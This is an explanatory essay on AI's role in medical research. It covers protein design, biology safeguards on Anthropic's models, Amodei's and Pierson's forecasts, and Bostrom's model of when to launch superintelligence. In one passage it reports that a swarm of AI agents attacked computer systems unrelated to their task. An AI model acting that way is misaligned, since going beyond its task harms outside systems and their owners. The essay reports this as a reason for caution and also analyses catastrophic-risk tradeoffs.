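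It is also hard to know how much the AI added. A specialist might have thought of the same drugs, and the experts who chose which suggestions to test contributed to the success. In a better experiment, scientists would test equal numbers of ideas from the AI and from specialists without knowing the source of each.

### Proteins designed by a language model

A more recent result draws on many more laboratory measurements. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two of the company's general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview, designed protein binders.

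Claude did this by running specialised models that protein designers already use. It chose where on the target the new protein should attach, ran the design software, improved the results over several rounds and selected the most promising candidates. Anthropic's staff chose the targets, wrote detailed instructions, gave Claude access to papers and powerful computers, and fixed technical problems, but they gave no scientific guidance after the start. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets.

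Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets (27%), and Claude succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets:

| Model | How it worked | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets at once, 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets at once, 48 hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | One target at a time, 24 hours each | 35.1% |

Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical for such projects, based on a public collection of results. Other designers worked on different targets and may have had less computing power, so the comparison is inexact. Each 48-hour session could use up to 12,500 hours of processor time, as much as about 260 advanced chips running continuously. Many of the targets are also standard test cases, with published results that Claude could learn from.

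Adaptyv Bio's competitions allow a closer comparison, since human teams had designed binders for the same targets. For the target RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' entries, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. But none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a target of major anti-inflammatory drugs, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not.

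To isolate Claude's contribution, an experiment would have to give human experts the same software, computing power and targets. Most of the ability to design proteins comes from the specialised models. Claude mainly replaces the days or weeks of work that a computational expert spends running them, which could matter a great deal to laboratories without such an expert.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can do routine chemical analysis. Claude Opus 5 used raw data from a laboratory's instruments to measure a sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Its two analyses ran in parallel and took 23 and 19 minutes. The laboratory's report came four days after its first measurement, but that includes time spent waiting. For one type of spectrum, its chemists spent only about two minutes processing each one. The test covered a single sample, so it does not show how often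 Claude makes mistakes.

None of this is close to a new medicine. The company says that designing a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug, and that small binders are not a standard type of drug. It also says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations. That fits the case of rentosertib, whose developers will have spent far more time on human trials than on finding the molecule.

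### Limits on Claude Fable 5's answers about biology

An AI model that can help design a medicine may also help someone design a weapon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and blocked it from answering almost all questions about biology. A classifier, which is a separate, smaller AI system, checked each request and sent those it flagged to a less capable model.

Anthropic explains its decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone who wanted to cause harm. Legitimate and dangerous research can also look alike. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

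Anthropic could have held back the whole model until it had a more precise classifier. It estimates that this would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who had no interest in biology.

The restriction hindered medical research. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who works on AI in medicine, writes in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic) that it made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. The restriction also affected work with no obvious danger. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, in another programming language. The classifier immediately flagged the request, and the system offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro eventually finished the new version.

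A classifier has the same difficulty as a screening test, because it has to find a few dangerous requests among many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous, and that the classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block 99 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 7,500, and it takes time to do that without missing more dangerous requests.

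Some of the anger in June was about a separate restriction on help with AI research, which Fable 5 at first applied without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that the biology restriction came with a visible notice. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic soon agreed to tell users about the AI research restriction too. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist, had complained that this restriction would hold back people who build AI tools for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. If he is right, rules meant to slow AI research could also slow the development of specialised medical models.

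### What has changed since June

The dispute briefly became irrelevant when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June. Patro explains that Anthropic could not check the citizenship of every user, so it withdrew the model until the government lifted the controls a few weeks later.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday health questions and help doctors with more clinical tasks. It still could not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design, so Anthropic described it as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

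Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic has begun to offer approved professionals versions of its models, including the Mythos models, with looser restrictions on biology. IntuitionLabs says the programme was open only to invited researchers. It describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic later said that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government, and that other biologists and chemists would remain limited to its Opus models for now.

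Even after checking their users, AI companies still have to judge which research is dangerous. 24matins' *Anthropic a bloqué des chercheurs après des usages sensibles de Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked several users whose biological research it considered risky, including work on viruses and toxins. The article points out how difficult it is to separate legitimate science from dangerous uses.

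Specialised biological models can also be misused. A protein-design model has no information about how its user plans to use the proteins, and Google DeepMind left viral proteins out of its public AlphaFold database for safety reasons. Many of these tools are freely available and remain so under the restrictions on Fable 5, but the restrictions withhold an assistant that could help a less skilled person use them. This matters because Claude's main contribution in the protein experiment was to do the work of an expert operator.

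### Which benefits depend on general-purpose models

The medical uses of AI with the strongest evidence do not depend on frontier models:

| Benefit | Kind of AI | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding more breast cancers with fewer readings | Specialised | Randomised trial with 105,934 women |
| Zasocitinib for psoriasis | Mostly physics-based simulation | Phase 3 trials |
| Rentosertib for lung scarring | Specialised | Small phase 2a trial |
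| Predicting protein shapes | Specialised | Comparison with experimental structures |
| Designing binders without an expert operator | General-purpose, running specialised models | Binding measured in the laboratory |
| Proposing new uses for existing drugs | General-purpose | Experiments on cells |
| Finding errors in radiology reports | General-purpose | Comparison with radiologists |
| Diagnosing difficult scans of many kinds | General-purpose | Test cases, with scores still below radiologists' |

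A pause on training new frontier models would not remove the benefits in the last four rows either, as long as people could keep using the existing models. Opus 4.8 was already able to design binders, and hospitals could check reports with today's models.

The pause would instead delay improvements, which have been fast on difficult scans. If companies had stopped training new models in August 2025, the best score on Radiology's Last Exam might still be 30%. Drug research would lose less at first than the models' abilities suggest, because most biologists cannot yet use the strongest models for their work. A more capable model would help them only if its developer also found a safe way to give them access.

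## Amodei's forecast of rapid cures and Pierson's reply

How much patients would lose from a pause on frontier models depends on what better models would do for them. Dario Amodei, who began as a biologist and now runs Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Emma Pierson, the computer scientist who criticised the restrictions on Fable 5, doubts that AI will cure cancer soon.

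Amodei and Pierson both have personal reasons to want faster cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Pierson, whom Amodei mentored when she was a student, carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* forecasts the effects of what he calls powerful AI, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Once such AI exists, he expects it to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, summarises the results Amodei imagines, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

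Amodei imagines powerful AI as a virtual biologist, not as software that analyses data for biologists. It would choose experiments, direct people or robots to carry them out, and invent new methods. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

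Amodei gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and neglected, so money was not the main obstacle. And most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

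These reasons come from past successes. Nobody has a similar list of clever ideas that failed because an experiment took too long or gave an unclear answer, so people who judge from the successes may overestimate how much talent alone can achieve.

Amodei accepts that experiments would limit how quickly AI could make discoveries. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies in people often take years. If a discovery requires three 18-month experiments in sequence, it takes four and a half years however quickly AI plans them. But AI could run many such projects at the same time, given enough laboratories. This is why he believes a century of progress could happen in ten years but is very sceptical that it could happen in one year.

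### How fast trials would have to be

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects.

A rough calculation supports him on the size of trials. Suppose 30% of patients improve on a placebo. If a drug raises this to 35%, researchers need about 1,370 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it raises the share to 60%, they need only about 40.

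Forty patients are too few to establish safety, however. Researchers must give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. A large benefit does not guarantee quick approval either. Zasocitinib works far better than a placebo against psoriasis, yet the FDA's decision is expected in March 2027, more than four years after the drug's phase 2 results in 2022.

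Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of fast approval. Approval took nine months, and he thinks it should have taken about two. But that was an emergency, and infections were so common that researchers soon learned whether the vaccines worked. Researchers cannot test a drug against ageing or slow scarring of the lungs that quickly.

The forecast depends heavily on this point. In the 2024 essay, Amodei assumes a drug could go through the whole process in about a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through today's regulatory pipeline.

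Suppose powerful AI immediately starts making discoveries ten times as fast as people do now. Until the first of its drugs get through trials, patients receive only drugs already under development, at today's pace. The table shows how much progress would reach patients within ten years:

| Time in trials and review | Years of progress at today's pace, after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 year (Amodei's assumption) | 1 + 9 × 10 = 91 |
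| 3.75 years (half of today's time) | 3.75 + 6.25 × 10 = 66 |
| 7.5 years (Amodei's estimate for today) | 7.5 + 2.5 × 10 = 33 |
| 10.5 years (the RAPS average) | 10 |

Patients would see nearly a century of progress in a decade only if trials took about a year. If trials took 7.5 years, patients would still see more than three times the usual progress, an enormous benefit. If trials took as long as the longest estimate, none of the new drugs would arrive within the decade. These calculations also assume that hospitals could test ten times as many drugs as they do now.

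### Why Amodei wants to slow down anyway

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* repeated the promise that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. It also called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to do much of the work of building better AI, and he feared that progress would outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he worried that a more capable swarm could do far more harm within 6 to 12 months.

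He thinks a slowdown is compatible with rapid cures partly because it would not halt development. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to work on alignment. When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

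An extra year or two is also short compared with the uncertainty in Amodei's forecast. Counting from September 2026, 5 to 10 years means 2031 to 2036. A two-year delay would move that to 2033 to 2038, which mostly overlaps with the original range. The delay would still matter to patients who died during those two years.

In his June essay, Amodei argues that governments should regulate frontier models more strictly, but he worries that drug regulators will be too slow to handle the new treatments AI helps create. Governments could slow progress on models and still approve drugs faster, because the two policies affect different stages of producing a treatment. Amodei's company would benefit from optimism about AI, and he acknowledges that critics accuse the company of hype and of seeking regulation for its own advantage.

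### Pierson's reasons for doubt

In The Atlantic, Pierson begins by contrasting cancer with the subjects in which AI has advanced fastest. A chess program can play unlimited games against itself, and the result of every game is known. In mathematics and programming, AI can also experiment freely and check the results. Data on cancer are limited because they come from laboratory experiments and trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer. Doctors cannot ethically experiment on patients at will, and the data they collect reveal only part of what goes wrong in the body's cells.

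Amodei answers that AI could invent better ways to collect data, as well as analyse existing data. That could help a great deal in the long run, but biologists would have to build and test each new method before using it to study a disease.

Pierson also argues that doctors and scientists have not yet taken full advantage of the AI they already have, including AlphaFold, image-reading software and chatbots. The evidence on AlphaFold and on radiologists working with AI supports this. But one of her examples suggests that new general-purpose models matter too. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe the analysis they want in plain English and AI does the rest. If companies had stopped training new models in 2023, her students might still be writing much of that code themselves.

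Most of the AI experts in a survey Pierson advised on also expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. She is nevertheless certain that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, and says she would welcome more powerful models if that were their only effect. Her main objection is that they will affect everything else too, and that institutions are not ready. This objection would hold even if Amodei's medical forecast were right, because it concerns the models' risks rather than their medical benefits.

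### More knowledge without more cures

Emilia Javorsky, the physician who spoke to the Center for Humane Technology, goes further and disputes that a lack of intelligence is holding medicine back. There are already more trained scientists than laboratories can support. She cites estimates that medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, while the number of newly approved treatments has stayed roughly flat.

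The 73-day doubling time cannot be a measure of useful knowledge, because it implies five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, every year. It probably reflects the volume of publications and data. The flat number of drug approvals is better evidence, but it mainly shows that more research of the usual kind has not produced more drugs. Amodei claims that much better researchers would make different discoveries, and past results cannot confirm or refute that claim.

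Javorsky's argument about biology is harder to answer. Biology has no set of rules comparable to the laws of physics for an AI system to reason from. The more scientists have learned about cancer, the more complicated it has turned out to be. It involves the immune system and the blood supply, and differs between patients and even between parts of one tumour. Javorsky thinks that even if graphics chips covered the whole Earth, they could not simulate one minute of a person's biology. If so, AI cannot replace experiments by reasoning from first principles, but it may be able to choose better experiments without a complete simulation.

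Javorsky also sees a danger in waiting for a future cure while current research is underfunded. Venture capital for new biotechnology is at a ten-year low, and investment in basic science and data collection is falling.

### The case for urgency

A 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay on the costs of caution makes a stronger case for speed than most opponents of a pause do, although its author wants to slow AI development. The essay was a response to a Twitter user who asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait.

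About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. If AI could prevent a tenth of them, each week of delay would mean about 105,000 more deaths. In the essay's scenario, hundreds of millions of AI researchers, all better than any human, replace tens of thousands of top medical researchers. The essay argues that anyone who expects people to cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving.

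Slow trials do not defeat this argument. As one commenter pointed out, if AI that can do human research arrives in 2035 and trials take five more years, the cure still comes in 2040 instead of 2200. The commenter added that AI might find reliable ways to test drugs without human trials, or help factories and transport companies deliver them faster.

But if a pause made AI arrive two years later, the cure would come in 2042, a delay of two years rather than the 160 years gained by having AI. The delay would approach 160 years only if the pause became permanent.

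The author hoped that medical advances would keep grandparents in their nineties alive, but still favoured going slowly because a catastrophe could be impossible to recover from. Another commenter had considered the question while his wife was dying and reached the same conclusion. Others challenged different parts of the argument:

- One thought that caution about large language models need not delay medicine, which mostly uses other kinds of AI. The same commenter conceded that a language model might one day automate medical research. Amodei likewise expects general AI to help people build specialised tools like AlphaFold.
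- Another replied that AI for biology could itself be extremely dangerous, because a system skilled at writing the genomes of viruses could threaten civilisation.
- A third asked why companies would share new cures with the poor, when many people already die of diseases that doctors know how to treat. Amodei is more hopeful, since he thinks that new medicines generally reach patients once they exist.

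### Where scientists say research gets stuck

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied how scientists already use AI. The researchers, most of them from Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research.

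In Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about a quarter. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output, or more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

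These results fit Pierson's argument that experiments limit progress, but also Amodei's, since he expects other limits to matter more as intelligence becomes abundant. The survey relies on self-reported estimates from scientists in many fields, recruited through online panels where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. It also found that language models and specialised models complement each other. Scientists use language models for coding, writing and general analysis, and specialised models for predictions in their field. Better language models might therefore make specialised ones more useful.

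Anthropic's economists analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude for the company's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports their estimate that if AI did all the non-physical work, scientific output would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields but only three to four times in biology and chemistry. Scientists in laboratory fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If everything else took no time, they could complete 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as many projects. Anthropic's more detailed model, which holds the research budget fixed, gives a somewhat higher figure.

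Even a fourfold increase is well short of Amodei's tenfold. The two figures measure different things, because Amodei counts major discoveries and the model does not fully account for the quality of hypotheses. The model also leaves out some equipment and material costs. With current AI, the estimated increase in chemistry is only 1.41-fold.

Robots could raise these limits. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a system that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic says the system cuts this to hours or minutes. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be too expensive.

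Most scientists expect AI to help despite these limits. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of respondents expect it to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) cautions that the survey had only 250 respondents and measured expectations, not acceleration.

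### Who could shorten each stage

Amodei's June essay lists ways AI could shorten drug development if regulators accepted them. The table applies his suggestions to the planned schedule for the lung drug rentosertib. The last three stages, and part of the one before them, have yet to happen.

| Stage of rentosertib's development | Months | What could shorten it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
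| From target to candidate molecule | 18 | Better design software | Developers |
| Preparation for human trials | 13 | Predicting toxicity instead of testing several animal species | Developers and regulators |
| Phase 1 and phase 2a | 25 | Choosing doses more accurately | Developers and regulators |
| Gap before phase 3 | 25 | Faster planning and agreement on the next trial | Developers and regulators |
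| Recruitment for phase 3 | 26 | More hospitals, or fewer patients on a placebo | Hospitals and regulators |
| Last patient's treatment and analysis | 13 | Measures that reveal a benefit sooner | Regulators |
| Application and review | 9 | Faster review | Developers and regulators |

The first stage is the only one developers could shorten without anyone else's agreement. Some of the time savings in later stages would require better AI, for example to predict which drugs are toxic, but regulators would also need evidence that they could trust the predictions.

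Recruitment is the longest stage. Amodei suggests, among other things, a synthetic control arm, in which data on other patients replace some or all of the placebo group. If half of the 320 patients were meant for the placebo group and data could replace them all, recruiting the other 160 at the same rate would take 13 months instead of 26. But the trial would lose its random comparison. An error of 40 mL of lung capacity in the substitute data would be a large part of the benefit of nearly 100 mL that researchers hope to find.

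For a more typical drug, take The Scientist's estimates of six years for discovery and two to three for preclinical tests, and Amodei's seven to eight years for the regulatory pipeline. Using the middle of each range gives these totals:

| | Discovery | Preclinical tests | Trials and review | Total | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16 | |
| Half the discovery time | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 13 | 3 |
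| Half the time in trials and review | 6 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 12.25 | 3.75 |
| Both | 3 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 9.25 | 6.75 |

Halving the time for trials and review would save slightly more than halving discovery. These later stages take 10.5 years in the RAPS average, so halving them would save 5.25 years. The difference is much larger for drugs that AI has already helped to discover quickly. Halving rentosertib's 18 months of discovery would save nine months, while halving the 98 months from phase 1 to approval would save about four years.

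### What a slowdown would delay

A pause can still harm patients even when trials are long. If a drug reaches patients ten years after its discovery, a pause that delays the discovery by two years means they get the drug two years later than they otherwise would.

That changes if ideas are already waiting for a laboratory to test them. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and has a backlog of 40. If AI supplied no new ideas for a year, the laboratory would still test 20 and have 20 left. It would expect fewer successes that year only if the missing ideas were better than those it tested. For example, if each waiting idea had a 5% chance of success, the laboratory could expect one success from its 20 tests, but it could expect two if a new model supplied ideas with a 10% chance. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that many scientists have such a backlog, so the medical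 value of new models may depend less on how many ideas they produce than on whether they can pick better ones.

Amodei's combination of slower AI and faster drug approval could bring some cures forward. If a slowdown delayed a drug's discovery by two years, but reforms saved 3.75 years by halving its time in trials and review, patients would get it 1.75 years sooner than with no slowdown and today's rules. They would still get it two years later than with the reforms alone.

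## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

The main harm of slowing AI down is that patients die waiting for a cure, and the main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence, weighs the two in a formal model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He looks for the launch date that would be best for people alive today.

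About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing all diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon might help, if the patient survives the wait.

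The model uses the person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations. Bostrom left the impersonal view, which would include them, for later work.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's population is younger than about 30. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

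If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%

With a 50% risk, for example, people could expect 700 years on average instead of 40.

This threshold depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If it gave them 41 years, which is closer to the gain from ordinary medical progress, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 41, or 2.4%. The trials of AI in breast screening and of rentosertib and zasocitinib have not yet shown that patients live longer.

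If death rates are constant, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy only if its risk of killing everyone is below the share of deaths it would prevent. Cancer causes almost 10 million of the 62 million deaths a year, so the limit for an AI system that cured every cancer and did nothing else would be 16%. The real limit would be lower, because many of the people it saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

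Bostrom also considers the quality of the extra years. If each year after launch were worth twice as much as a year today, the threshold would rise to 98.6% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years and to 67% for a life expectancy of 60 years.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after researchers have made the technology safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400, or 0.07%). Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and k the rate at which safety research reduces that risk.

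Waiting changes a person's expected years of life in three ways, each given here as a rate per year of waiting:

- The risk falls by k × p. Success is worth 1 ÷ m1 years, so this adds k × p ÷ m1 years.
- The person lives through a year of ordinary life, which adds one year.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m0, and lose the (1 − p) ÷ m1 years they could have expected from it.

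Waiting pays as long as the two gains exceed the loss:

k × p ÷ m1 + 1 > m0 × (1 − p) ÷ m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms with p gives:

p > (m0 − m1) ÷ (k + m0)

People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right. Bostrom reaches the same condition with calculus in the paper's Appendix A. Because the risk shrinks exponentially, the wait is the natural logarithm of (starting risk ÷ target risk), divided by k. With k = 0.10 and a starting risk of 50%:

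Target risk = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.10 + 0.025) = 19.4%

Wait = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.194) ÷ 0.10 = 9.5 years

About 21% of the people alive today would die during the wait, and the launch would still have a nearly 20% chance of killing everyone. Even so, a person's chance of surviving both would rise from 50% to 64%, and life expectancy would rise from 700 years to about 900.

Bostrom's own table gives 9.4 years. In the table, 10% is the share of the risk that research removes each year, which corresponds to k = −ln(0.9), or 0.105.

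The wait depends heavily on what success would bring. This table uses the same formulas, with k = 0.10:

| Life expectancy after success | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 19.4% | 9.5 years |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 6.7% | 20 years |
| 41 years | 2.4% | 0.5% | 46 years |

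Beyond a certain point, a longer life makes little difference to the wait before launch. A reader on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary and that a million years would lead to an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but in the formula, a million years shortens the wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2.

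The model also assumes that death rates fall on the day of the launch, although new treatments would need testing and manufacturing. Even if the treatments took ten years to arrive, the best wait before launch would still be about 9.5 years, because the lag would be the same whenever the launch took place.

The speed of safety research matters much more. These are some of the waits in Bostrom's table, with one correction:

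| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The forum version gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. A reader who recalculated the table got 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

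The best wait before launch is short when research is fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It can also be short when research is very slow, because people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If research lowers the risk by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model at any risk up to 69%. This is one of the model's least intuitive results, and it follows from counting extinction only as the deaths of everyone now alive.

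### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a 40-year one is worth about 18. As a result, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Bostrom models this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This table adds his assumptions one at a time, with research that removes 10% of the risk each year:

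| Assumptions | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Remaining risk after the wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting the future can favour either a later or an earlier launch. In Bostrom's model, if life after launch is twice as good as life before it, a 3% discount rate shortens the optimal wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

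None of these changes brings the remaining risk close to zero. With the moderate risk aversion Bostrom assumes, the model still leads to a launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Someone who finds that unacceptable must be far more risk-averse than he assumes or care about something the model leaves out.

### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom then drops the assumptions that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. He expects the research to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it in their work. He expects the research to slow down again later, as they run out of easy improvements.

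In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence is ten years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 30% by the time the system existed, then to 16% over the next 1.3 years. He calculates that people should launch the system at that point.

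If they could also choose how quickly to build the system, they should build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. They would launch ten years earlier, at a risk of 26% instead of 16%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a similar reason, Dario Amodei saw little use in a pause in 2023.

However, the length of the pause largely reflects Bostrom's assumptions. Most of the pauses in his table last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumes research slows down. Nobody has measured how quickly research would reduce the risk from a finished superintelligence, so the model supports a short pause only if he has guessed the rates roughly right.

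Tests could help people decide when to stop waiting. In another version of the model, the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 99% or any of five values in between, with an average of 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If researchers tested it before doing any other safety work, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

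Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary halt could also become permanent, which would lose all the medical benefits.

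These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead over competitors for extra safety work, since this pause needs no new authority and ends when the others catch up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. He considers government moratoriums riskier, and he criticises the unlimited international treaty that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose.

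### Medical progress without superintelligence

Better medicine can lower the death rate before anyone launches superintelligence. In the example with k = 0.10 and a starting risk of 50%, suppose that it halves m0, so that people have 80 years left instead of 40:

Target risk = (0.0125 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.10 + 0.0125) = 10.5%

Wait = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.105) ÷ 0.10 = 15.6 years

The best wait rises from 9.5 years to 15.6, because fewer people die during each year of delay. If medicine cut the death rate by only 10%, the best wait would be 10.3 years.

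In this model, medical progress that does not need superintelligence is therefore a reason to wait longer. People who cite AlphaFold or AI-designed drugs as a reason to hurry towards superintelligence have to show that such progress will soon stop without it. A treatment like zasocitinib, which improves life without obviously extending it, also slightly favours waiting, because it makes the years before launch better.

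In a section on shifting mortality rates, Bostrom accepts that effective treatments against ageing could push the best launch date back considerably, even before they arrived, if people expected them soon. If people knew that age-related decline would slow by 90% in five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years, when the technology was much safer. Waiting 50 years would then lead to as many deaths as waiting 9.5 years at today's death rate, because the rate would fall to a tenth of today's after the first five years.

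Bostrom doubts that such progress will come quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. AI just short of superintelligence could even raise the death rate, by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. If mortality changes suddenly at that point, he thinks it is more likely to rise than fall.

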